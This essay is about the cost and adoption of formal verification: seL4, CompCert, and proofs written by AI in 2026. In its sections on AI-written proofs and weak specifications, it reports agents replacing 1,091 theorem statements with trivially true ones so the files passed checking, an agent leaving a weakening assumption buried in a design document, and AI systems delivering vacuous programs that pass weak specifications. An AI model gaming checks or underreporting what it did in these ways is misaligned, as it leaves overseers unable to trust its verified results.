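The seL4 group argues that its proof was cheap for what it provides, compared with conventional certification. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, have seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of level 6 at $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for a program the size of seL4. (The 2009 paper printed a figure ten times as high, which the group later corrected as a typo.) Even at level 7, the highest, evaluators require formal work only on the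 design and use testing and inspection to connect it to the code.

In 2014 the group put its cost at $362 per line for both the kernel and the proof. Klein had earlier given about $700 per line for the full 25 person-years. The amount of work is nearly the same, so the two figures must be based on different labor costs. For 8,700 lines, the higher figure works out to about $240,000 per person-year and the lower one to about $140,000. Certification therefore costs nearly three times as much as proof at the lower labor cost, and less than one and a half times as much at the higher.

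Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria deal mostly with security properties rather than functional correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. He argues that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a vendor with a finished proof still has to pay for the rest of certification. CompCert had been in use for years when it was qualified in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, yet its website calls the qualification "a huge effort".

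Klein's better argument is that a machine-checked proof lets evaluators concentrate on the specification, the properties it should have, and the formal definition of C. They could use the same definition of C for many products, so the work of examining it carefully would be spread across all of them. That saving depends on other vendors also proving their code correct.

For developers who would not otherwise seek certification, the proof was several times more expensive than the alternative, ordinary engineering. Klein concluded that the method was not suited to casual software development.

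### Thirty years of unfinished kernels

The seL4 team completed its proof in July 2009, a little over four years after the main project began in April 2005. People had been trying to verify kernels since the 1970s. A group at UCLA finished 90% of its specifications and 20% of its proofs about the code in five person-years. Like the seL4 team later, it found that invariants dominated the work. The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), also from the 1970s, concentrated on design and never completed a substantial proof about its code, although later projects adopted its design method.

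The first completed proof of a kernel's code, in 1989, covered KIT, a highly simplified kernel of 320 lines of assembly code for an artificial machine. In the 2000s, the VFiasco and Robin projects tried to verify kernels written in C++. They precisely modelled much of the language but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel. Verisoft, a German project that overlapped with seL4, aimed to prove everything from the processor to the applications. It showed that this was possible, although some proofs remained unfinished and its kernel was about a hundred times slower than an ordinary one. Its successor tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's program for running virtual machines, but gave up and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised substitute.

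Compilers have a similar history. Researchers published a proof that a tiny compiler for arithmetic expressions was correct in 1967 and checked it by machine in 1972. It then took until the 2000s to verify a realistic compiler for most of C.

Better tools account for much of the change since the 1970s, when proof tools were rudimentary and even pointers were a serious difficulty. The seL4 team started with Isabelle, which had already been in development for a long time, and still spent 9 person-years extending it and building libraries before and during the kernel proof.

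## Whether proofs written by AI remove the cost

In 2026, AI systems wrote the proofs for a small Unix-like kernel, for a new compiler, and for a version of CompCert in another proof assistant. The kernel took two researchers 102 days and the CompCert port took one expert six weeks, where earlier teams had needed years. People still had to decide what the theorems should state and how to organise the proofs. Some of the worst mistakes in these projects were theorems that were too weak.

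### An untrusted writer and a strict checker

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, often makes plausible mistakes. Somebody has to find these in ordinary code, but they are harmless in a proof because the core of the proof assistant rejects any invalid step. A model can therefore attempt a theorem hundreds of times, and only one attempt has to succeed. CompCert uses a similar check to catch mistakes made by its unproved register allocator.

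Isabelle has a command, `sorry`, that accepts a goal without proof, and Rocq lets users declare axioms, which are statements it takes as true. Experimenters should therefore count a proof only if it contains no placeholder like `sorry` and relies on no unexpected axiom.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a program that searches for proofs of seL4 theorems in a loop:

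1. Isabelle displays the current goal and what the proof may assume.
2. A language model proposes 128 possible next steps. Each step consists of a proof command and usually some lemmas, which are statements that somebody has already proved.
3. Isabelle tries each step and replies with the goals that remain or with an error message.
4. Simple rules repair the rejected steps. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the program substitutes existing ones with similar names. If the command doesn't fit the goal, it tries the same lemmas with other common commands.
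5. Two further tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, and the program drops any goal that is false. It continues from the goals it reached by the steps that the model rated most likely.

If the loop runs out of attempts, an older Isabelle tool called Sledgehammer passes the 16 most promising goals to automatic provers, which try to finish them.

One seL4 theorem states that a test of whether two capabilities refer to the same object gives the same result whichever capability comes first. The program explored seven ways of breaking this goal up, and succeeded by treating each kind of capability as a separate case. Sledgehammer then proved the few cases that remained. The kernel's developers had proved the theorem differently, by showing that if two capabilities pass the test in one order, they also pass it in the other.

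### Results on existing proofs

He and colleagues trained two small models on about 26,000 seL4 theorems and tested them on others. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a whole seL4 proof at once, without feedback from Isabelle, and tested it on files that seL4's developers list as important. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) used two Rocq projects instead: hs-to-coq, which includes proofs about Haskell's standard library, and Verdi, the framework for distributed systems.

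| Study | Theorems | Models | Help and attempts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazıt and colleagues | 187 from hs-to-coq, 579 from Verdi | Five, including GPT-4o and o4-mini | Earlier part of the file and relevant definitions; one attempt | At best 52% and 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 from seL4 | One with 7 billion parameters | Definitions and lemmas from the human proof; up to 256 attempts | 52% |
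| He and colleagues | About 2,800 from seL4 | Two, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters | Current goal, Isabelle's replies and Sledgehammer | 70% and 78% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the theorems and the help differ. Sledgehammer alone proved 40% of the theorems in the last row.

The program by He and colleagues succeeded less often on theorems with longer proofs. It proved only about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs have more than 10 lines. It proved 78% of all the theorems, but these account for only 36% of the lines in the human proofs. Effort is roughly proportional to length, so 36% is a better guide to the work saved. He and colleagues also estimate that an expert working with the program would save 71% of the effort. To get this figure, they gave the program the first part of each human proof and let it finish. An expert who is still looking for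 a proof doesn't have the right first part, so the estimate is probably too high.

Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right lemmas. Zhang and colleagues' model proved 57 of 105 sampled theorems when given the lemmas and definitions from the human proof, and 24 without them. GPT-4o's success rate on Verdi fell from 31% to 7% without the surrounding file and definitions. In the failed searches that He and colleagues analysed, 61% of the errors were references to lemmas, commands or definitions that did not exist in that context.

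All these proofs were public, so the models may have seen them during their original training. Some of the longer proofs that the models produced for Verdi were identical to the originals, which is direct evidence that they had. The evidence is weaker for seL4. Zhang and colleagues removed the test theorems from their own training data, and 94% of the successful proofs differed from the human ones. Before this training, the same model had proved only 1 of the 105 sample theorems. But a model can also benefit from having seen a very similar theorem. The larger model from He and colleagues proved 89% of a random selection of theorems and 70% of those from parts of seL4 that it had not trained on. The second group was also harder, so the gap can't all be due to familiarity.

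Computing time was cheap compared with labour. A search with commercial models cost about $4.10 per theorem, so trying all 29,125 theorems in the seL4 dataset once would cost about $119,000, less than one person-year of work on the kernel at the group's rates. However, the best version that used a commercial model proved only 52% of a sample of 200 theorems.

He and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a seL4 theorem with a three-step proof. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. Within months, newer models were completing far longer proofs. They worked as agents that could edit files, run the proof assistant and decide what to try next.

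### Whole kernels and compilers

Some early projects with AI agents used a human-written proof as a guide. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* is about CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq.

 

This experience report (2026) describes how a language model wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one of the compiler's passes in roughly 96 hours. Its template was a proof that human experts had developed over several months for a related pass. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, May 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote all of Axon's code and proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. Rinard thinks nobody needs to read the verified code, but he still combines the proofs with testing, translation validation and audits.

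*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, using many Claude Code agents running in parallel. Unlike seL4, xv6 runs on several cores at once, allows interrupts inside the kernel and includes a file system, and it wasn't designed for verification. The proof covers the compiled binary, so it doesn't rely on the C compiler. It also covers a few user programs. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of RISC-V processors.

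The proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009. Part of the difference comes from a much more detailed hardware model. Rocq has to check all these lines even if nobody reads them, and slow checking delays every further change.

If both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or a little under one person-year of 220 working days. At this rate, a million lines of code would take about 140 person-years, compared with 1,260 at the rate of seL4's refinement proofs. Like the earlier estimate, this extrapolation from one small kernel assumes that effort grows in proportion to code. The xv6 proof also doesn't cover confidentiality or show that programs keep making progress.

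*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents to move the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6-astra. They turned 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. The recorded sessions used 83.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The expert wrote 1,071 messages totalling fewer than 30,000 tokens. Of these, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical points, and only three suggested a technical solution.

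This was a translation, so the agents had a complete specification and a working proof to follow. Later, in 24 hours of work without further instructions, GPT-6-astra designed and proved three new optimisations for the Lean version, including loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body so that the compiler can improve successive rounds together. These and other adjustments made a set of test programs run 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert. In the same time, the model made the Rocq version's programs only 2.3% faster and added no new optimisation pass. Wang and colleagues made one attempt in each system, so the difference may be partly luck.

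### Which parts of the work AI has taken over

Writing a proof for a finished theorem is only one part of verification. Most of the work on seL4's first refinement proof went into invariants, and the experiments with AI-written proofs of seL4's theorems left people to find the invariants.

| Task | Experiments on seL4 | CompCert in Lean | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | AI, mostly short ones | AI | AI |
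| Finding invariants | Already done | Mostly already done | Researchers and AI together |
| Writing specifications | Already done | AI translated them | Researchers set the goal; AI drafted many of the details |
| Maintaining proofs after changes | Not tested | AI added new passes | AI, slowly and with supervision |

Most of the evidence on invariants comes from the xv6 project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proofs once a function had a clear specification, but poor at choosing abstractions and at deciding which part of a concurrent program controls which data. For the file system, the agents first proposed invariants strong enough to prevent crashes, but these did not connect the blocks on the disk with files and directories, so every system call needed a proof about individual bytes. The researchers had to impose a description in terms of files and directories, and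 a strict boundary around the log that protects the disk during a crash.

Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to the goal. The researchers usually stopped it, discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. In three cases they needed three attempts. They partly blame themselves for these failures, because they had not fully understood the problem when they set the task. Failed attempts were still useful, since a nearly complete proof showed exactly where a specification needed to change.

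Maintenance was also difficult. Agents wrote new specifications and proofs more easily than they revised old ones, and tended to fall back on the previous design. When the researchers adopted a more realistic model of how cores share memory, one agent spent about two days repeatedly redesigning the proofs for the disk cache. Two other agents then reviewed the plan, and after about ten exchanges over a few hours, the first agent finished the proofs in about two hours. So AI can help repair proofs, but there is no equivalent yet of seL4's record of changes to a kernel over many years.

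### A specification that is provable but too weak

If proofs become cheap, specifications may become the main source of difficulty. Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a verified binary search, which should return the position of an entry, or −1 if the list does not contain it. The specification is:

- Precondition: the list is sorted.
- Postcondition: if the result is a position in the list, the entry is at that position.

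A correct binary search meets this specification, but so does a function containing only `return -1;`. It never returns a position, so the postcondition is always true, and the proof takes one step. The real search needs an invariant and a longer proof. An AI system that keeps the first program to pass the check might therefore deliver the useless one. To exclude it, the specification must also require that the entry is not in the list when the result is −1.

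Trying to prove a theorem easily exposes a statement that is too strong. In the CompCert port, one theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its assumptions, which made it false. The agents could not prove it and found a counterexample. Proof work does not expose a statement that is too weak, because weakening a statement only makes it easier to prove. In the same port, the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which anyone can prove immediately. Lean accepted the files, and other agents found the mistake only when they compared the files with the Rocq originals.

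Something similar happened in the xv6 project. The theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover the damage a crash might do. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of the assumption near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file away the finished parts, and then had to strengthen the theorem and its proof.

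A weak specification inside a larger program is less dangerous. If a database relies on the binary search and needs −1 to mean that an entry is absent, the proof about the database will fail until somebody strengthens the search's specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore review the specifications of individual functions less strictly. They had to make sure that the final theorem was meaningful and the machine model was accurate, and they compared the model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Even their final theorem permits a system that never prints anything, which they ruled out by running xv6.

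Writing seL4's abstract specification took only a small part of the total effort. If proofs took less work, the specification would mainly become a larger share of that total, and it wouldn't necessarily take more work than before. Checking specifications may be the larger task. Wang and colleagues' project used 59% of its tokens to review and repair the translated definitions and statements, and 27% to reconstruct most of the proofs. They think in retrospect that they could have stopped reviewing earlier, but they also had an original to compare every statement with, which a new program wouldn't have.

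### An AI-written compiler without a proof

In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini published an experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler with little supervision. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), the experiment took two weeks, cost about $20,000 in fees, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler had no correctness proof, and in an early test it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar generator.

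Regehr (2026) then tested the compiler with YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith. The failure rate on programs from each generator is therefore below about 15 in a million, with 95% confidence.

The 11 bugs were mostly basic mistakes about how C converts numbers. In one case, when working out which branch a program would take, the compiler treated conversions as if they never changed a value. But converting 256 to an 8-bit number gives 0, so the program could take the wrong branch. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC. He was impressed by the repairs, but he thinks the compiler has no practical use for people who work on production compilers, partly because it doesn't optimise.

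Testing was effective here because Codex could compare the compiler with GCC and LLVM, which served as examples of correct behaviour. Most new software has no reliable older version to compare it with. Codex's one bad repair came from a test program with undefined behaviour. The tests also covered only the parts of C that the two generators produce, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every program CompCert compiles.

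Jones found in *An LLM generated C compiler* that the compiler handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting incorrect ones. At least one of its optimisations also appeared to do nothing, although its code was present. A proof of semantic preservation would have exposed wrong conversions in the parts of the compiler it covered. It would not have exposed the ineffective optimisation, because a pass that changes nothing preserves the meaning of every program.

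## Why so few systems are verified

By 2026, some electric cars and web browsers ran verified software, and a verified compiler had earned certification credit for an airliner's computer. Most programmers still relied on operating systems and compilers that nobody had proved correct. The cost of proofs partly explains this, but companies also make little use of proofs that already exist.

### Products and pilots

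In September 2024 the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of the ONVO L60, an electric car whose body control runs on an operating system based on seL4. Qu (2024) reported in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* that more than 600,000 vehicles had SkyOS, NIO's family of operating systems. Nearly all of these must have had other members of the family, which NIO had been shipping since 2022, because the seL4-based one had been in mass production for only about a month. Heiser says NIO has since added the seL4-based system to updated versions of other models, and he also mentions unnamed national security systems that use seL4.

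The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* labels its examples by stage of development. Three are commercial products. One, MEP's SureVoice Solid, is part of the system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. The other two, a design tool and an operating system, are for building further products, so they are limited evidence of what ends up in use. A hypervisor for data centres, from the Swiss start-up Neutrality, is still in development, and two entries are demonstrations on American military research aircraft. The list is incomplete because many developers can't or don't publish what they build.

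CompCert's commercial users are harder to count. The German company AbsInt has sold the compiler since 2014, and its paper *Formally verified compilation* names four. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert in 2017 for a nuclear industry project, under the strictest category of the standard IEC 60880. Airbus is deploying it in undisclosed projects in Toulouse. The other two are research: a German project to build a terrain warning system, and a test aircraft at the Technical University of Munich. According to AbsInt, the university can fly the aircraft without full certification because a safety pilot can disconnect the computer at any time.

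Verified cryptography runs on far more machines than seL4 or CompCert. Firefox has included routines from the HACL* project since 2017. Google's BoringSSL, the library that Chrome uses for encrypted connections, contains arithmetic code from another project, Fiat Cryptography, and the Linux kernel has code from both. The proofs cover only these routines, and the rest of the browser or kernel is unverified.

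Cloud companies also tend to apply formal methods to selected parts of their platforms. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel et al., 2020), one of about 130 specialists surveyed described how Microsoft's Azure checks network access rules for dangerous settings, such as a remote-login port left open. Such a check can prevent a security hole, but it does not show that the software enforcing the rules is correct.

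### What the ATR qualification earned

At the beginning of 2026, CompCert was qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. AbsInt and CompCert's developers say this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from the use of a compiler. Such credit lets the applicant count the compiler's use as evidence towards an objective in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and so do less of the usual work for that objective.

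One such objective concerns the difference between source code and machine code. Because a compiler can make mistakes, applicants normally test the machine code even if they have verified the source. With CompCert, semantic preservation means that what is proved about the source also holds for the machine code. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), formal verification of the source can therefore replace tests that the machine code meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions.

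The announcement comes from the vendor and gives no figures for the tests the ATR project avoided or the money it saved. Only developers who formally verify their source code can get the saving in AbsInt's example, and few do. CompCert's website lists a February 2012 paper about compiling flight control software, but the qualification did not come until fourteen years later.

### What practitioners blame

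The survey by Garavel and colleagues offered a list of possible obstacles to wider use in industry, from which each expert could choose up to 12. These are some of the results:

| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit into the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
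| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Standard certification processes don't properly include the methods | 46.9% |
| The methods address only a small part of all problems | 36.9% |
| They cost too much and bring no visible immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| They are too slow for current deadlines | 17.7% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |
| Development practices change too often and too quickly | 8.5% |

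These opinions come from people who have made careers in formal methods and may find it easier to blame other people's training than the methods. Two other surveys included people from industry and found similar obstacles. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, questioned 216 practitioners and researchers, who intended to use formal methods more than before but found them hard to use. The main difficulties were scalability, skills and education. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people in American aerospace, including staff from Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. The top three categories of barrier were education, tools and the industrial environment (contracts, schedules and changes of personnel). The organisers chose people with a known interest in the subject, so this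 survey also leaves out companies that had never considered formal methods.

All three surveys were about formal methods in general. These include automatic techniques such as model checking, which require much less of their users than a proof like seL4's.

### Price, specialists and repeated proof

Cost is one reason few people start new proofs. Heiser thinks an effort like seL4's is justified only for something that many systems can reuse. But the cost of a proof can't explain why companies ignore one that already exists, since anyone can download seL4 and its proofs for free. NIO still had to pay for everything else. Its team grew from two or three people to about 40 so that it could build file, network and device services, a standard programming interface and development tools on top of the kernel. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" for this reason. If AI makes proofs cheap,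 companies will still need to do this other work, although AI may make that cheaper too.

Most of the experts in the survey also expect formal methods to pay for themselves. Only 2% saw no return on the investment, but only 15% thought the return was immediate. A manager who has to show results this year could therefore agree with the experts and still decide against a proof.

Specialists are scarce. According to Heiser, most successful seL4 products came from companies that worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Qu also reports a continuing shortage, though of developers with microkernel experience. NIO nevertheless had a car in production about three years after it started, so a determined company can train or hire the people it needs. Low demand may be partly responsible for the shortage, since few engineers will spend years learning a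 skill that hardly any employer asks for. One of the experts looked for signs of industry demand for formal methods in job offers, software licences and research contracts, and found few.

Fewer than one in ten experts in the survey blamed the pace of change in industry, which gives little support to the idea that few systems are verified because proofs must be repeated after every change. CompCert's developers released five versions between July 2023 and February 2026. Engineers at Amazon have set up proofs about part of s2n, the company's library for encrypted connections, to rerun automatically whenever the code changes. Chiari (2025) studied companies that use Dezyne, a commercial tool whose users include Philips, and found that formal methods did not disrupt their existing processes and that dividing a system into smaller parts was enough to deal with problems of scale.

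These examples are all favourable to proof in some way. CompCert's passes are largely independent, the s2n proofs are mostly automatic, and Dezyne's users don't write proofs by hand. A change to a kernel can require far more work, as happened with seL4's reply capabilities. The experts may also underestimate this obstacle because few of their projects reach long-term maintenance.

### Features, specifications and old code

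Missing features have kept users away from seL4. In 2009 Klein and colleagues limited the proof to a single processor "for the time being", and companies that want to use several cores are still waiting. Heiser thinks usability was the biggest barrier and that new operating systems built on seL4 have removed it. His group develops one of them, LionsOS, which already runs the Foundation's website. It is too early to tell whether LionsOS will bring in many new users.

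Speed is a weaker explanation. AbsInt says that code from CompCert runs about 20% slower than code from GCC at its third optimisation level, which would matter in a data centre, but about twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC. Speed was an argument for CompCert at MTU, which calculated its control software's worst-case running time and found that the processor load was about 28% lower than with its conventional compiler.

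The lack of a usable specification is a more serious obstacle, because a proof can't begin without one. Hoare (1996) observed in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that most cancelled projects had begun to fail while people were still working out what the customer wanted, and that customers constantly change their minds. Many of the experts who thought formal methods were only partly ready for industry considered them ready only in fields with well-understood requirements. Others pointed out that nobody can list every possible attack on a system in advance. The seL4 team, however, wrote its abstract specification fairly quickly without a standard to copy. A kernel call has a definite effect on memory and threads, but it is much harder to say precisely what makes a navigation screen good or a credit decision fair, and much software is of that kind.

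Existing code is also hard to verify. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and its developers did not structure them for verification. The seL4 and CompCert teams started from scratch. Companies can rarely do that, because their old code contains years of bug fixes and their customers depend on its quirks. The AI-assisted proof of xv6 shows that people can verify a kernel that wasn't designed for verification, but xv6 has fewer than 7,000 lines.

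seL4's developers offer a way round this: a company can keep its old software, including Linux itself, in a virtual machine on top of the kernel. LionsOS can reuse Linux drivers in the same way. The old code is no more reliable than it was, and Heiser advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices.

### Buyers and regulators

A buyer can't see whether a program is correct. A verified product and an unverified one may pass the same demonstration, but the verified one will probably cost more or do less. More than half of the experts thought that companies give too little attention to quality and security, and one complained that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". Suppliers also have difficulty justifying a higher price for a proof, because the evidence that formal methods are effective and easy to use is, according to Gleirscher and Marmsoler,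 scarce and largely anecdotal, with few comparative studies.

Customers do pay for verification when failures are expensive for them or for the supplier. Three of the experts saw virtually no gap between research and practice in hardware companies, which have used formal methods for a long time. A manufacturer can't patch a faulty circuit, so it bears much of the cost of its own mistakes. Another expert cited cryptocurrencies, where a single bug can cause an enormous financial loss. Phone app developers can usually fix a bug in the next update and leave the inconvenience to their users. The expense of failure explains the pattern of adoption better than price or training does, because industries with access to the same tools and graduates still differ in their use of formal methods.

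Certification rules could encourage proof when buyers don't ask for it, but they have often rewarded other things. Some experts complained that regulators look at the development process more than the product, and that some standards still mention methods from the 1980s. The years that passed between CompCert's first use on flight control software and its first certification credit support this complaint. However, the 2017 nuclear qualification and the ATR qualification show that the rules allow credit for proof, though earning it takes a lot of work. Nearly all the experts also expected formal methods to make certification easier. Most software never goes through certification, so the rules can't be the main reason its developers don't prove it correct.

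### What the successful cases share

Verification has succeeded most clearly on small pieces of code that have a precise specification and whose failures have serious consequences. Cryptographic routines are the best example. A routine may have a few hundred lines, a mathematical formula defines the right answer, and the formula doesn't change once it is standardized. A mistake can expose the data of millions of people. seL4 has around 10,000 lines, and every program running on it depends on it. CompCert is larger, but its developers could start from the C standard, which changes slowly, and its customers build aircraft and nuclear equipment.

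Reuse is just as important. A browser company pays once for a verified routine that runs on every user's machine, and a kernel or compiler can serve hundreds of products. A similar proof would be a poor investment for a program that one company uses in one office.

Designers can create some of these conditions. The modules of LionsOS are separate programs, most with fewer than 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one common network controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, verifying such modules with automatic tools looks feasible, and he expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027. The modules can be this simple partly because each is written for a particular use, whereas Linux has to serve almost everyone.

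None of these conditions guarantees success. Several of the kernels that earlier researchers failed to verify were also small and important.

### Reliability without proof

Perhaps most software doesn't need a proof. Hoare, who had helped to found the field, argued this in his 1996 essay. Telephone exchanges, he wrote, were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, although in the 1970s it had been reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. A study had reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, and only about ten of them were due to software errors.

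Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the methods of other engineers. Experienced colleagues reviewed designs before anyone wrote code. Tests exposed weaknesses in a team's methods as well as faults in the product. Programmers also built in more protection than they needed, such as routines that searched a running system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. In one kind of system, these routines raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. They sometimes lost data, which was acceptable in a telephone exchange but, as Hoare noted, would not be in air traffic control.

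He also explained why removing bugs one at a time works so well. People use even general-purpose programs in very similar ways, so the bugs that affect them show up early, and those that remain hardly ever matter. His estimate for a mature system goes like this:

1. A typical remaining bug causes trouble once in about 5,000 years.
2. Users report about 100 new bugs of this kind each year.
3. The system must therefore contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them.
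4. Correcting 100 a year for 1,000 years would remove 100,000, or only 20%.

Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point both supplier and customer are better off leaving such bugs alone. On this view, buyers who refuse to pay for proof are often being sensible. Twenty-two years later, in *Software quality*, Cook (2018) thought the essay still sounded mostly contemporary, because systems had become far larger and the question remained.

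The estimate assumes that people will keep using the system as they always have. An attacker looks for inputs that no ordinary user would send. A bug that would cause trouble by chance once in 5,000 years can do so every day once somebody knows how to trigger it. This is the main reason Hoare's argument is weaker for internet-connected software than it was for telephone exchanges. Heiser argues that mainstream operating systems must contain thousands of faults, and cites a count of about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. Yet Linux remains very popular, so most of its users evidently find that rate tolerable, or at least preferable to the alternatives.

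Experience also takes time to accumulate. One expert surveyed in 2020 had seen military systems do surprisingly well without formal methods, but nearly all were new versions of systems already in service. The expert thought it would be very hard to gain similar confidence in a completely new system. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) also objects that Hoare's essay mentions human operators only as a source of errors, although they also keep systems running. If so, some of the reliability he credits to engineering comes from people who notice faults and work around them, and software that runs without such people may be less reliable.

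Hoare credited theoretical research with ideas that programmers now take for granted, including types and structured programming. He advised researchers keen on proof to concentrate on the most critical parts of large systems, such as the code that coordinates simultaneous activities, allocates resources or recovers from partial failure. Testing can miss bugs there for years, and they can then cost millions. seL4's proof covers code that allocates resources, but the kernel largely avoids simultaneous activity.

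## How a small verified part protects an unverified system

Hoare's advice to concentrate proof on the most critical parts of a large system assumes that a correct part can do some good among incorrect ones. It can do so under three conditions:

- The verified component controls the critical action. A verified program that merely records the commands to an aircraft's motors can't prevent a dangerous one.
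- The rest of the system cannot bypass it. A verified program that checks commands is useless if other programs can write to the motors directly.
- Its guarantee does not depend on the rest behaving well. If another program can overwrite the checker's memory, the proof no longer describes what happens on the machine.

A small verified part can easily fail to protect the system around it. In a browser, verified cryptography routines control the encryption, but they share memory with unverified code, and a bug in that code could overwrite their data or reveal the keys. CompCert's guarantee also depends on the program it compiles, and doesn't hold if that program has undefined behaviour. seL4's theorems hold even when the programs running on it are hostile, so seL4 can keep other verified components separate from unverified code.

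### A limit on what any program can change

This separation depends on integrity, the property that a component can change only what an access policy lets it change. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) represents the policy as a set of triples such as (camera, Write, image buffer). Each triple consists of a component, a kind of authority, and what the component has authority over. The seven kinds of authority include Read, Write, Send, Receive, and Everything, which means complete control.

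Suppose a kernel call by some component leads from state s to state s′. Integrity, written integrity(s, s′), requires every kernel object to meet at least one of several conditions, of which these are the most important:

- The object belongs to the component that made the call.
- The object is the same in s′ as in s.
- The object is a thread waiting for a message, the caller has Send authority over the channel on which it waits, and the call only delivers the message and wakes the thread.

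The remaining conditions cover similar cases, such as receiving a message, and similar rules apply to the memory that programs use. If integrity(s₀, s₁) and integrity(s₁, s₂) hold, then so does integrity(s₀, s₂), so the limit still applies after any number of calls. Between calls, the processor lets a program write only to memory listed in its page tables, and the policy also counts those tables as authority.

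This argument does not depend on the component's code, so it applies equally to a ten-line program, to Linux with its millions of lines, and to any code an attacker has put in their place.

The theorem places conditions on the policy. A component with complete control over another can make it act on its behalf, so the policy must treat the two as one. It must also do so if one component can send capabilities to another along with its messages. In 2011 these conditions ruled out using one of seL4's optimisations between components that distrust each other, because the optimisation gave a client too much authority over the server it called.

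Some systems nevertheless need a component with power over others. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The routing software is an untrusted copy of Linux. Whenever the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager deletes this copy and starts a fresh one with access only to the new network. The manager can reach both networks, so the theorem cannot limit what it does, and somebody has to prove that its code behaves correctly. The proof about the whole device uses the theorem for the periods when the untrusted components run and the proof about the manager for the periods when the manager runs. Showing that secrets don't leak between the networks also requires a proof of confidentiality.

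### A camera program and a flight controller

Suppose a small helicopter has one computer running seL4, with a camera program and a flight controller on it. The access policy is:

| Component | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Camera program | its own memory, the camera | its own memory, the camera |
| Flight controller | its own memory, the height sensors | its own memory, the motors |

An attacker finds a bug in the camera program and replaces it with code of their own. This code can ruin the pictures, but it cannot do any of the following:

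- It cannot change the controller's memory or send commands to the motors, because its page tables include neither.
- It cannot stop or delete the controller, because it has no capability for the controller's thread.
- It cannot acquire such a capability, because authority confinement keeps every component within the policy.

The controller may still contain mistakes of its own, but the attacker cannot add any.

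The theorem leaves out time, and a controller that reacts too late can crash the helicopter just as surely as one that reacts wrongly. If the controller has a higher priority than the camera program, the camera program can't keep it waiting. A harder case arises when a less critical program needs to react faster than the controller. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, gives the example of a control loop that needs up to 3 milliseconds in every 5, and a network driver with a higher priority. The real-time version of seL4 can limit the driver to 3 microseconds in every 10:

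1. Five milliseconds contain 500 periods of 10 microseconds.
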